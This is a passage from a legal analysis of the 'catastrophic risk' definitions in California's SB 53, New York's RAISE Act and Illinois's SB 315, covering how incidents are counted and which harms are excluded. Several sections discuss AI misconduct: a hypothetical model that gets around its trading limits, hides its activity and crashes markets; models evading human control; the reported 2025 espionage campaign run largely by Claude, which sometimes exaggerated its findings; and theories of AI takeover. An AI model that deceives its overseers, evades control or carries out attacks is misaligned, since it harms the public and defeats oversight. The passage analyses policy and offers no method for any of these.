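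Developers also have to judge in advance whether a potential harm would count as one incident or several. A company that foresees its model committing fraud can describe the same scenario as one large campaign or as many unconnected crimes, and that choice may determine whether the risk appears in its published assessment.

### Whether the phrase also limits deaths

The definition gives the casualty threshold, then the property threshold, followed without a comma by the phrase "arising from a single incident." The phrase could limit both kinds of harm or only property damage. On the narrower reading, 51 deaths would count however many separate events caused them.

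Courts have a grammatical rule for each reading. Under the last-antecedent rule, a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words immediately before it. The leading modern case is *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). It concerned a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for abusing an adult. The US Supreme Court held that it still counted, because "involving a minor or ward" applied only to the last item.

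The series-qualifier rule has the opposite effect. When a list has a simple parallel structure, a phrase at the end normally applies to the whole list. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that covered automatic dialling equipment able to "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". The Court held that the final phrase applied to storing as well as producing, and a comma before the phrase supported that reading.

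State courts would interpret these laws, and the California Supreme Court's leading case is *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982). The statute in that case protected police officers against a list of measures that ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment", and the court held that only transfers had to be for punishment. It also treated a comma before a qualifying phrase as a sign that the phrase applies to everything earlier in the list. SB 53 has no such comma, so the narrow reading may have a slight advantage in California on grammar alone.

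A strong objection to reading the single-incident requirement as not applying to deaths is that the list of conduct wouldn't apply to them either. The words "single incident" are followed by "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so the list describes what the model must be doing in that incident. Any foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths would then be catastrophic, even if the deaths came from bad medical advice that doctors had reviewed.

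The list would also make little sense on the narrow reading. It includes murder and assault, which harm people but usually don't damage property, yet murders by a model would count only if they also caused more than $1 billion in damage.

Legislative staff read the single-incident requirement as applying to both the deaths and the damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the two as bullet points in its analysis for the September hearing, then wrote that "such harm" must arise from a single incident. Its July analysis (2025) used the same layout for the earlier wording. California courts may consult documents like these when a statute is ambiguous.

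Outside summaries differ on whether "in a single incident" applies to the deaths, the property damage or both. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, puts a comma before the phrase, which suggests that it applies to both. Davis Wright Tremaine punctuates its summary of the Illinois law the same way. Mayer Brown (2025), another firm, labels the deaths "(a)" and the damage "(b)" and places the single incident inside "(b)". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* inserts "or result in" before the damage, which also seems to attach the incident to property alone. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, instead ties the incident to the casualties alone, referring to "a mass casualty incident or substantial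 monetary damages".

These passages are short paraphrases with no argument for a reading, so they show only that the sentence is easy to misread. The broad reading is very likely correct. An attorney general seeking to apply SB 53 to a series of separate deaths could cite the act's instruction to interpret it liberally, but this would hardly justify a reading that separates deaths from the list of conduct.

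### How the wording narrowed

SB 1047 had no general limit on the number of events. In AGORA's copy, the words "series of cyberattacks" appear only in the provision on critical infrastructure, where they let the damage from several attacks count towards the $500 million threshold. The provision on crimes by lightly supervised models could cover several acts without those words, because it applied to harm from a model "engaging in conduct" of a criminal kind, and conduct can consist of any number of acts.

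AGORA's copy of New York's first RAISE Act also did not require the 100 casualties or $1 billion in damages to come from one event or occur within a set period. Losses from a model that defrauded thousands of people over three years could therefore have reached the damages threshold.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 introduced a limit under which harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A scheme is a plan that may take many acts to carry out, and under federal fraud law one scheme can have thousands of victims. California's stalking law defines a course of conduct as two or more acts over a period of time "evidencing a continuity of purpose". Either a scheme or a course of conduct would have covered a long campaign by one model if its parts were connected.

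By 5 September, both alternatives were gone from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not include this change in its list of amendments that had narrowed the bill. The closest entry is "narrowing and refining various definitions", and its only example is the merging of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk. Committee staff did, however, remove the deleted words from their explanation of the threshold. They also cut a sentence from July saying that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations".

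When a legislature removes words from a bill before passing it, California courts treat the removal as strong evidence that the law does not cover what those words described. A prosecutor who argued that a connected series of frauds is one "incident" would therefore be asking the court to restore the deleted word "scheme". The prosecutor could reply that legislators considered the deleted words redundant, but "incident" and "scheme" have plainly different ordinary meanings.

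This evidence is less direct in New York and Illinois, whose legislatures copied the shorter phrase without having deleted the longer one themselves. But New York repealed a text with no single-incident condition and replaced it with one that has the condition, so a New York court could reasonably conclude that its legislature accepted the limit too.

### Counting by cause or by effect

Courts have long experience of counting events in insurance disputes. A policy may cap the payout for each "occurrence" or apply a deductible to each one, so large sums can depend on whether the court finds one occurrence or several.

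Judges can count events by effect, so that each injured person or damaged building is a separate event, or by cause, so that all the harm from one source is one event. Most American courts say they count by cause, but they must still choose which cause to use, because a chain of events has many. A factory explosion might result from a spark, a faulty valve or a decision years earlier to buy cheap valves. A court that treats the purchasing decision as the cause will find fewer events than one that chooses the spark.

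The insurance litigation over the 2001 World Trade Center attack shows how much the definition of "occurrence" can matter. Two aircraft hit two towers about 17 minutes apart. One policy form grouped all losses from "one cause" or "one series of similar causes", and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that this made the attack one occurrence. Other policies left "occurrence" undefined, and in 2004 a jury found that the attack counted as two occurrences for nine insurers.

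State courts have reached different results in cases closer to diffuse harm. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), an oil company lost diesel fuel in more than 600 thefts, each far too small to exceed the deductible. California's Court of Appeal held that the thefts could count as one occurrence if they were all part of an organised scheme.

New York's highest court has been stricter. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), General Electric faced claims from a vast number of people exposed to asbestos in its products, and argued that all the claims came from one failure to warn. The court disagreed and treated each person's exposure as a separate occurrence. The court considered whether the incidents were close in time and place, and whether they belonged to one unbroken chain of causes.

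The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Nicor v. Associated Electric & Gas* (2006), after a gas company's workers spilled mercury in customers' homes while removing old equipment. The court treated each spill as a separate occurrence, despite the company's general practice, because each resulted from its own mishap.

These insurance decisions can guide courts on the AI laws but do not bind them. They concern the word "occurrence", which the policies often defined, rather than "incident". Courts also tend to resolve doubts about a policy in the customer's favour, which can lead them to find one occurrence in one case and several in another. Still, the disputes show that judges in different states could count the same AI disaster differently, although the three legislatures used identical words.

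### Three examples

In each of the following examples, the total harm exceeds one of the numerical thresholds.

#### Six hundred frauds

A frontier model, acting without supervision, impersonates executives and persuades 600 companies to send it $2 million each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Each fraud would be theft by false pretense if a human committed it, so the conduct is on the list.

If incidents are counted by effect, the frauds are 600 incidents, each a tiny fraction of the threshold. They might be one incident if counted by cause, provided a single instruction or goal led the model to commit them all. The *EOTT* decision supports that result, since it let hundreds of thefts count together as possible parts of a scheme. But the legislature removed the word "scheme" from SB 53, so the frauds probably fall outside the enacted definition, although they would have met the July wording.

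The theft might qualify if the model instead broke into one payment system and emptied 600 accounts in an hour, which most people would call one incident. The loss and the number of victims would be the same, but the thefts would share a time, place and method.

#### One self-spreading program

An unsupervised model releases a program that copies itself across networks and destroys data. The program costs 4,000 firms $300,000 each, again $1.2 billion in total.

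Few courts would count by effect here, which would give 4,000 incidents. After its release, the program spreads without any new decision, so the harm comes from one chain of causes even under New York's stricter approach. Counting one incident also fits ordinary usage. The NotPetya program hit companies around the world in June 2017 and did an estimated total of more than $10 billion in damage, and the White House later described it as one cyberattack. The example probably meets the definition if enough of the cost is damage to property and not, for instance, a fall in share prices.

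It is less clear whether the attacks are a single incident if the model breaks into the 4,000 firms one at a time, studying each network, choosing a different weakness and deciding each time whether to continue. This looks like the "series of cyberattacks" in SB 1047, but SB 53 has no equivalent phrase. The attacks are therefore less likely to count as one incident under SB 53, even though a model that can plan each intrusion separately may be more dangerous than one that releases a crude program.

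#### Sixty conversations

A company updates its model, and the new version sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. Over a year, 60 people die after separate conversations with it.

The comparison with asbestos suggests that New York's courts would count 60 incidents. Each user had a different history and a different conversation, months apart from the others, and the company's single mistake resembles General Electric's failure to warn. The Illinois decision on mercury also supports counting 60. A court might instead count one incident, because the faulty update is a common cause.

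Some software faults do look like one incident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They failed at nearly the same time and in the same way, and people described it as one outage. A change in a chatbot's manner that affects a few users in different ways over many months is much harder to describe as one event.

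Even if a court treated the 60 deaths as a single incident, they would probably fall outside the definition because the list of covered conduct does not clearly include encouraging suicide. The deaths would qualify under the narrow grammatical reading, which applies neither the single-incident requirement nor the conduct list to deaths. They would not have qualified under the July version of SB 53, which required more than 100 casualties.

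| Example | Total harm | Counting by effect | Counting by cause | Likely result under the enacted wording | July 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 frauds of $2 million | $1.2 billion | 600 incidents | Possibly one, if one plan connects them | Outside, because "scheme" was deleted | Inside |
| One program, 4,000 firms | $1.2 billion | 4,000 incidents | One | Inside, if the loss is property damage | Inside |
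| 60 deaths after 60 conversations | 60 deaths | 60 incidents | Possibly one, through the faulty update | Outside, unless the phrase limits property damage alone | Outside, because the threshold was higher |

### Reported losses

The clearest official figures on diffuse harm are for fraud. The FBI's *2025 Internet Crime Report* (2026) counts more than 22,000 complaints from the public linked to AI, with reported losses of about $893 million. Total reported losses from internet crime that year were nearly $21 billion.

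The AI-related losses average about $40,000 per complaint, so it would take about 25,000 frauds to reach the $1 billion that the state laws require from one incident. The FBI's national total for a whole year, across all criminals and AI tools, is below that amount. Total losses could multiply several times without any single fraud coming close to the threshold.

The figure does not measure how much harm frontier models caused. Victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI, and many never complain, so the true total may be much higher. But a complaint may also mention AI when the tool made little difference. Some voice- and face-cloning tools are specialised programs that may not be foundation models. Human criminals also direct most frauds, and the definition excludes thefts by a model under meaningful human supervision. Removing the single-incident condition would therefore bring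 only part of the $893 million within the definition.

Figures on self-harm are even harder to interpret. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week.

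That number measures users' distress, not deaths that the model caused or prevented. Some people in crisis might find a chatbot's answer helpful, and a small number might be harmed by it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A court can examine one such conversation closely, but there is no official count of deaths to which chatbots contributed. The total could be large because so many people use chatbots, but the scale of use doesn't show that it is.

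### Theories of catastrophe without an incident

Some researchers argue that the worst outcomes from AI could also develop without a single decisive event. They are concerned with existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

Philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe from AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. An accumulative one builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure infrastructure, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption. Society might survive each harm alone, but the harms interact. For example, a population that no longer trusts its news sources will respond badly to a power failure. Society gradually loses the ability to absorb shocks until a triggering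 event causes an irreversible collapse.

The definition might cover the event that triggers a collapse of civilisation. For example, an unsupervised cyberattack on a power grid that killed more than 50 people could count as a single incident involving listed conduct. But a developer could assess that attack as though society had not already been weakened. The slow damage that made the attack fatal to civilisation would not itself count as a catastrophic risk.

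*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, goes further by describing a catastrophe that can happen without a triggering event. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak, because institutions that neglect them function badly.

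If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Competition then puts any company or country that keeps humans in important roles at a disadvantage. The paper argues that as people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others. For instance, companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to shape laws, and governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes would have less reason to resist. Humans could eventually lose the power to change course without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning the result.

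None of the three laws covers this process. It involves no single incident, and it need not involve weapons, crimes or evading anyone's control, since people would hand over each decision voluntarily. It might not kill anyone for decades. Restoring the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would not bring it under the laws, because the process has no common purpose.

One objection is that people would notice and respond. If their AI systems remained obedient, citizens could use them to understand what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that obedience to individual users does not solve a problem of competition. Each company might see the danger and still automate to avoid losing customers to a rival. This is plausible, but governments have sometimes controlled damaging competition, as they did with child labour and leaded petrol. It is unclear whether they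 would act while voters still had enough influence to make them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that change will be fast. They argue that powerful technologies take decades to spread through an economy because organisations have to change how they work. They expect people to keep control of AI and spend more of their work supervising it. They take diffuse harms such as inequality and concentrated power seriously, but do not think these make a loss of human control likely. If they are right, societies will have more time to adapt, but slower change would not by itself stop people from gradually losing influence, and might make the loss harder to notice.

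The historical evidence is also mixed. Some governments that get most of their money from oil and need little tax from their citizens have become less accountable to them, which fits the theory. Norway has large oil revenues but remains a strong democracy, probably because it had firm institutions before it found the oil. Dependence on citizens therefore matters, but other things also keep a government responsive. Both theories are arguments about possible futures, and neither includes a tested estimate of how likely its outcome is.

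California's legislature appears to have deliberately left "systemic risks" out of SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used that term for risks from widespread reliance on AI, including job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. It also warned that flaws in a few widely used models could disrupt healthcare and finance. But the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 refer only to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions".

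### The case for the requirement

Without some limit on adding up deaths from separate incidents, almost every popular model would count as a catastrophic risk. Suppose 600 million people use a model, and each year it materially contributes to the death of one user in every ten million. That is 60 deaths a year, enough to pass the threshold, even if the model also saved thousands of lives by giving good medical advice. The term would then mostly reflect how many users a company had. Developers might fill their safety plans with ordinary accidents and pay less attention to weapons and loss of control.

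A single incident also gives reporting deadlines a workable starting point. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. These deadlines make sense after an explosion or a cyberattack. If deaths were instead added up over time, a company would have to decide which death brought the total above 50 and when it should have known about the earlier ones. The three trade groups that sought changes to SB 53 already complained, in the letter printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that developers might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days.

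Attribution is also easier after a single attack, because investigators can examine the model's records and work out what it did. Deaths spread over a year may be visible only as a change in statistics. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, so even a substantial effect from one chatbot could go undetected.

Other laws deal with many everyday harms. Prosecutors can charge fraudsters, and injured people can sue companies for defective products. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. New York has a similar requirement for AI companions, and Illinois restricts the use of AI in therapy. Rules written for these products are likely to help vulnerable users more than addressing the same harms in a developer's catastrophe plan would.

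These arguments justify refusing to add up unrelated accidents, but they are much weaker when one model carries out a connected campaign. The developer could use the model's records to link 600 frauds as easily as to explain one cyberattack, and could report the campaign once it found the link. Other laws might punish the fraud afterwards, but they generally would not require the developer to assess before release whether its model could run such a campaign. Individual victims may also have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, or may not know which model deceived them.

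The July wording separated these cases better than the enacted wording does. A legislature could restore "scheme, or course of conduct", or define an incident to include related acts by the same model with a common goal or cause. It could also add a time limit, as insurers do when they treat all the damage from a storm within 72 hours as one event. A limit that short, however, would exclude a longer criminal campaign. Defining incidents by a common goal would cover the 600 frauds if they shared one goal, while misuse of the same model by 600 unrelated users would still count as separate incidents.

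## Kinds of harm and conduct the definition leaves out

A disaster can arise from a single incident and still fall outside the definition if the definition doesn't list the type of harm or the model's conduct. California, New York and Illinois count only deaths, serious injuries and property losses, and only if a frontier model was giving expert help with a weapon, acting unsupervised in one of a few named ways, or evading control. These two lists probably exclude more risks than the express exclusions do.

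### Injury and property

None of the three laws defines "serious injury". In AGORA's copy, SB 53 refers elsewhere to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so "injury" without either qualifier in the definition might include severe mental illness. SB 1047 had used "great bodily injury", and dropping "bodily" may have widened the term. However, the definition puts serious injury next to death, so most readers would take it to mean physical injury.

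California defines property as "tangible or intangible property," and the same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill. Bank balances, bonds, patents and digital currency can therefore count as well as buildings, but none of the three states' definitions specifies what makes something property.

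A single theft of intangible property can exceed the threshold, as when hackers took about $1.5 billion in digital currency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Stolen secrets can also count as property, since the US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property. The owner still has a secret after a thief copies it, but the secret may lose most of its value once a competitor has it.

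The July 2025 version of SB 53 described the loss as damage to "rights in money or property", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded, and New York's first RAISE Act used nearly the same phrase. The later change in wording probably made little difference, because money is property. In September, after the text had changed, the committee's staff still used the old phrase to explain the bill.

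SB 1047 was broader on this point. In AGORA's copy, the cyberattack provision counted $500 million of "damage" without specifying what had to be damaged. A developer might have had to include factory output lost during a blackout, which SB 53 probably does not count.

### An AI-driven market crash

Suppose an investment fund lets a frontier model trade within fixed limits. The model gets around the limits, hides what it is doing and sells so much that share and bond prices collapse. The definition lists evading a user's control as covered conduct, and the crash is plausibly a single incident. Whether the definition covers the crash then depends on which of the losses count as losses of property.

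A fall in share prices does not count, however large. Under section 22757.16 of SB 53, "loss of value of equity" is not damage to or loss of property, and section 1423 of New York's amended act has the same rule. Share prices can fall far without lasting harm. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion of US share value disappeared within minutes, and most of it returned the same afternoon.

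The equity clause also prevents double counting. If an explosion destroys a $2 billion refinery, the owner's shares will fall partly because it no longer has the refinery, so adding the fall in share value to the damage would count some of the same loss twice. Without the clause, a cyberattack on any large public company could pass $1 billion in damage through investors' reactions alone. Equifax, a US credit bureau, lost about a third of its market value in just over a week after it disclosed a data breach in September 2017.

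But the clause makes no exception for lasting losses. A retired person who has to sell shares at the bottom of the crash loses the money for good, and that loss still doesn't count. Stolen shares are different, because the owner loses the property itself, not just some of its value.

Bonds are debt, so the equity clause does not mention them. If a company defaults, its bondholders lose money it owed them, which is clearly a loss of property. A fall in a bond's market price is less certain to count. A regulator could argue that excluding falls in equity value implies that falls in the value of other assets count. A developer could reply that the bond still exists and may still pay in full. It could also cite the committee's September analysis, which described the equity clause as an amendment that "clarifies" the bill rather than changing it.

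The form of ownership could also matter. A mutual fund share is legally equity in the fund, so a fall in bond prices might count for someone who owns the bonds directly but not for someone who owns them through a fund.

Workers who lose their jobs in the crash would add little to the total. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), the California Supreme Court treated wages that workers had already earned as their property. Most of what workers lose in a recession is pay they have not yet earned, which is only an expectation.

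Lost business income is probably excluded for the same reason. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company had expected a commission of more than $30 million on a military sale that went to a competitor. The California Supreme Court held that the company had no ownership interest in the money. The court also distinguished lost income from property damage in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), brought by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. These cases involved unfair competition and negligence, so they can guide courts interpreting SB 53 but do not bind them.

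This limit matters for cyberattacks, which often cost more in lost trade than in destroyed equipment. The shipping company Maersk estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost it between $200 million and $300 million, including lost business. A developer that left out lost business would reach a much lower figure than the totals newspapers report.

The definition covers damage to institutions least of all. Nobody owns public confidence in a stock exchange, a court or an election, so losing it is not a loss of property. If the model also wiped the exchange's records, the cost of rebuilding them might count as damage to intangible property.

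In a crash this large, defaults and bank failures alone would probably cause more than $1 billion in losses. The equity clause therefore matters most for sharp falls in share prices that do little other damage. The conduct requirement could matter more, because if the fund's managers had approved the same trades, the model would not have been evading anyone's control and none of the losses would count.

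### Cyberattacks that a person directs

The largest gap in the list of conduct concerns cyberattacks. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so a meaningful amount of any of the three excludes the attack. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to find a weakness in a hospital network and write a program that exploits it. The criminal then runs the program, and 80 patients die. The definition does not cover this attack, although it would cover the same 80 deaths if the model had given the criminal expert-level help with a nerve agent.

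The legislative record describes a wider danger than the statutory text covers. SB 53's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that concern the legislature. The committee's staff warned that hostile groups, including government-backed ones, could use models to attack power grids. They also listed writing the code for a virus among the new abilities that justified the definition. These descriptions include people hacking with AI help as well as models hacking alone.

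Two earlier texts covered some cyberattacks directed by humans. The July version of SB 53 included models that "assist in" a cyberattack. SB 1047 included models "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack, but only on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's safety, health or economy. SB 1047 would have covered an attack in which a hacker followed a model's detailed plan to black out a city. General hacking lessons from a model would probably not have counted as precise instructions.

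The rule on evading control would be a poor way to fill the gap, because it concerns evasion by the model. Hackers often have to trick a model past its safeguards, and the developer then loses control of what it does. The hacker has evaded that control, though, and the model has done what its user wanted. The same is true when someone steals a model's weights and runs the copy. If defeating a safeguard counted as evasion by the model, most criminal uses of a well-guarded model would qualify, and the condition about human supervision would have little effect.

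Legislators may have dropped "assist" for a practical reason. Security staff have to find weaknesses to fix them, so they ask models for the same help as criminals do. Almost any model that can write software also assists with cyberattacks to some degree, and the July version did not require the help to be expert-level. Requiring expert-level help, as the weapons rule does, would have excluded trivial help while still covering some attacks that a person directs.

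The gap is smaller for the most capable models. If a model can carry out a serious attack alone, its developer should foresee that some criminals will let it do so, especially after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The developer must then assess the risk of unsupervised attacks, and many of the safeguards against them will also hinder human hackers. The gap matters more when a model greatly improves a skilled team's work but cannot finish an attack by itself, because its developer could truthfully report no catastrophic risk from cyberattacks.

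### The November 2025 espionage case

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Some outside researchers doubted that the model had worked so independently, partly because Anthropic published little technical evidence.

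Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't establish whether the human oversight was "meaningful", because none of the three laws specifies whether to measure it by the share of work people did or by the importance of their role. People did a small share of the work, but their role was important because they decided whom to attack and whether to continue.

A sensible test would be whether a person had enough information, time and authority to change what the model did. The operators clearly had the authority, because they could have refused to approve the next stage. It is less clear whether they had enough information. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so an operator relying on its reports might have approved a stage without understanding what had happened. On balance, the reported approvals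 look like meaningful oversight, which would put the campaign outside the rule.

The answer could change if a court looked at a shorter period, because a model might work for hours between two approvals and make hundreds of choices that nobody reviews. People supervised the campaign as a whole, but perhaps nobody supervised a single break-in that happened between approvals. The wording of the laws allows either the campaign or the break-in to count as the relevant "conduct", so a developer could favour the broader reading and a regulator the narrower one.

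The earlier texts would have made the case easier to classify. SB 1047 covered crimes by a model acting with only "limited" human oversight, and a campaign that a model mostly ran, with a handful of human decisions, fits that description well. New York's first act, in AGORA's copy, required only that there be "no meaningful human intervention". Someone who watched a model without stepping in would not have changed the classification under that act, but under the current laws watching may count as oversight.

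The case also shows a problem with using human supervision as the dividing line. A company's staff can stop an AI agent they supervise from doing harm, whereas spies who supervise one help it do harm more effectively. The laws require "human" oversight without specifying whose, so a criminal's supervision has the same legal effect as a responsible operator's. A legislature could fix this by counting only oversight that aims to prevent the harm.

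The espionage campaign probably did not meet the statutory threshold for a catastrophe in any case, since Anthropic reported no deaths and nobody has shown that the stolen information was worth more than $1 billion. It matters because it affects what a developer should have foreseen afterwards. A similar campaign against hospitals or power companies could kill people, and the developer would have to guess how closely future attackers would supervise the model to decide whether its assessment should include that risk.

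### Four crimes in place of hundreds

Apart from cyberattacks, the rule on unsupervised conduct covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft. Earlier texts reached many more crimes.

| Text | Cyberattack that a person directs | Crimes by a model | Human involvement allowed for those crimes | Residual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered if the model gives "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |
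| RAISE Act as first passed | Not named; possibly covered as aiding a crime | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No meaningful intervention | None |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Covered if the model can "assist" | Extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony | "Limited" intervention | None |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not covered | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | None |

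The July version of SB 53 covered arson, for example, because it is a serious felony in California, but the current list omits it. Under the enacted text, an unsupervised model that deliberately burned down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses would not commit a listed crime. The risk would still count if the model had hacked into the heating system or escaped its user's control. It would usually have to do one or the other, so the gap mainly affects models that already have permission to operate physical equipment.

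Dropping crimes based on recklessness and gross negligence matters more. Suppose a company puts a frontier model in charge of a dam, the model opens the gates despite clear warnings that people are camping downstream, and 120 people drown. A human operator who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter but probably not murder. SB 1047 and New York's first act could have covered these deaths, but the three current laws probably do not, unless the model was disobeying its operator.

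SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also covered "solicitation or aiding and abetting", which the current laws do not mention. Aiding a crime always involves another offender, so New York's condition about human intervention must have applied to the model's own act of helping. A model that coached a hacker might have met that condition if nobody reviewed its answers, although the hacker's questions could count as intervention. California's Penal Code treats a person who aids a crime as guilty of the crime itself, so a regulator could argue that SB 53 also covers a model that helps someone commit murder or theft. That argument would be harder to win, because a criminal who directs the model is supervising it.

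The three states list the same crimes but define them differently. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone with the present ability to do so. New York requires an actual injury, but its lowest degree of assault includes injuries caused recklessly. In Illinois, assault means making someone reasonably fear a physical attack, and the attack itself is a separate crime called battery. If a model recklessly injured 60 people, its conduct might therefore count as assault in New York but not in California. Read literally, the Illinois law would cover a threatened attack but not a surprise one, though an Illinois court would probably avoid that result by giving "assault" its everyday meaning.

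All these crimes also depend on what the offender intended or knew. The laws direct a developer to imagine a human doing what the model did, but they do not specify what that person would have intended or known. That can determine whether the conduct counts as murder. Investigators might infer a goal from the model's written reasoning, but that record can be incomplete or misleading.

### Manipulation, supervised systems and honest errors

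The definition omits mass manipulation, although the committee's staff described it at length before explaining the definition. They cited evidence that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, especially when they have personal information about the person they are talking to. They also described an experiment in which researchers secretly used chatbots posing as real people to try to change Reddit users' minds. One bot claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The staff warned that such methods, used at scale, could undermine democratic institutions.

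Most manipulation meets none of the definition's requirements. It changes beliefs and votes without killing anyone or destroying property, a person or company usually directs it, and persuading people is not a listed crime. Even deadly manipulation may not count. If a model spread a false rumour that set off a riot in which 60 people died, the deaths would count only if the model's conduct amounted to murder or assault, or if the model was evading control.

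Free speech law may help explain the omission. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they dealt with content such as disinformation and hate speech. A law that made AI companies publish their views on harmful persuasion could face a similar challenge. Requiring reports on nerve agents is easier to defend because it does not make a company take a position on political speech.

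The definition also leaves out infrastructure failures caused by a model under human supervision. Suppose a frontier model forecasts electricity demand, and human operators review its forecasts each morning. It badly underestimates demand before a winter storm, the grid fails, and people freeze in their homes. The Texas blackout of February 2021 shows the possible scale, as the state officially attributed 246 deaths to that storm. No part of the conduct list applies, because the model attacked nothing, obeyed its users and was supervised.

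The definition also leaves out ordinary mistakes by unsupervised models. For example, a model running a water plant alone could miscalculate a chemical dose and poison hundreds of people without doing anything that would be a crime if a human did it. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would not have covered ordinary mistakes either, but they could have covered grossly negligent ones.

The committee's account of malfunctions included unreliable output, bias and loss of control. Of these, only loss of control is listed separately as a type of conduct. This makes some sense, since product liability law and safety regulators already deal with faulty equipment, and a model that escapes control is a newer problem. But a regulator for power companies or water plants may see only its own industry's use of a model, and the developer is better placed to notice a fault that affects several industries at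 once.

### A closed list against a residual category

SB 1047 ended its list with a category for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. This might have included a deadly rumour, a flood caused by recklessness or a human-directed cyberattack outside critical infrastructure. Courts usually limit general words at the end of a list to things similar to the earlier items, so the category would not have covered everything. A market crash with no casualties might have been excluded because it threatens the economy rather than "public safety and security".

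A closed list gives developers certainty about what to test for. They can design tests for weapons advice, autonomous hacking and evasion of control, but they can't test for every other grave harm. This certainty mattered a great deal under SB 1047, which would have banned the release of dangerous models. If a first violation caused death or damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

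A closed list also limits paperwork and disputes. The trade groups that sought changes to SB 53 asked for a "brightline threshold" for whistleblower reports and complained that a phrase such as "specific and substantial danger" was inherently subjective. Their complaint was about employees' reports, not the list of conduct, but an open-ended category of harm would have given them more to object to. Developers might also have padded their own reports with remote dangers so that no one could accuse them of missing one.

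These arguments are somewhat weaker under a disclosure law. Wiener told NBC News, in remarks quoted by the think tank LawAI, that SB 1047 was "more of a liability-focused bill" and that SB 53 is "more focused on transparency". A vague category is a serious problem when a company can be punished for releasing a product that falls within it, but much less of a problem when the company mainly has to describe the danger and what it is doing about it.

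The case against a closed list is that lawmakers can name only the dangers they already know about. Models may gain abilities that nobody had in mind in 2025, and California's annual review of definitions does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The International AI Safety Report warned that waiting for stronger evidence of a risk "could leave society unprepared", a passage the committee quoted in July 2025.

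A residual category would solve only part of the problem, because a developer would still have to report only "foreseeable" risks. But it would help when a company discovers a new danger before legislators hear of it. AI companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks, as the governor's working group observed in a passage the committee quoted. Yet under the current laws, a company that discovers an unlisted way for its model to kill thousands of people has no duty to include it in its catastrophic risk assessment.

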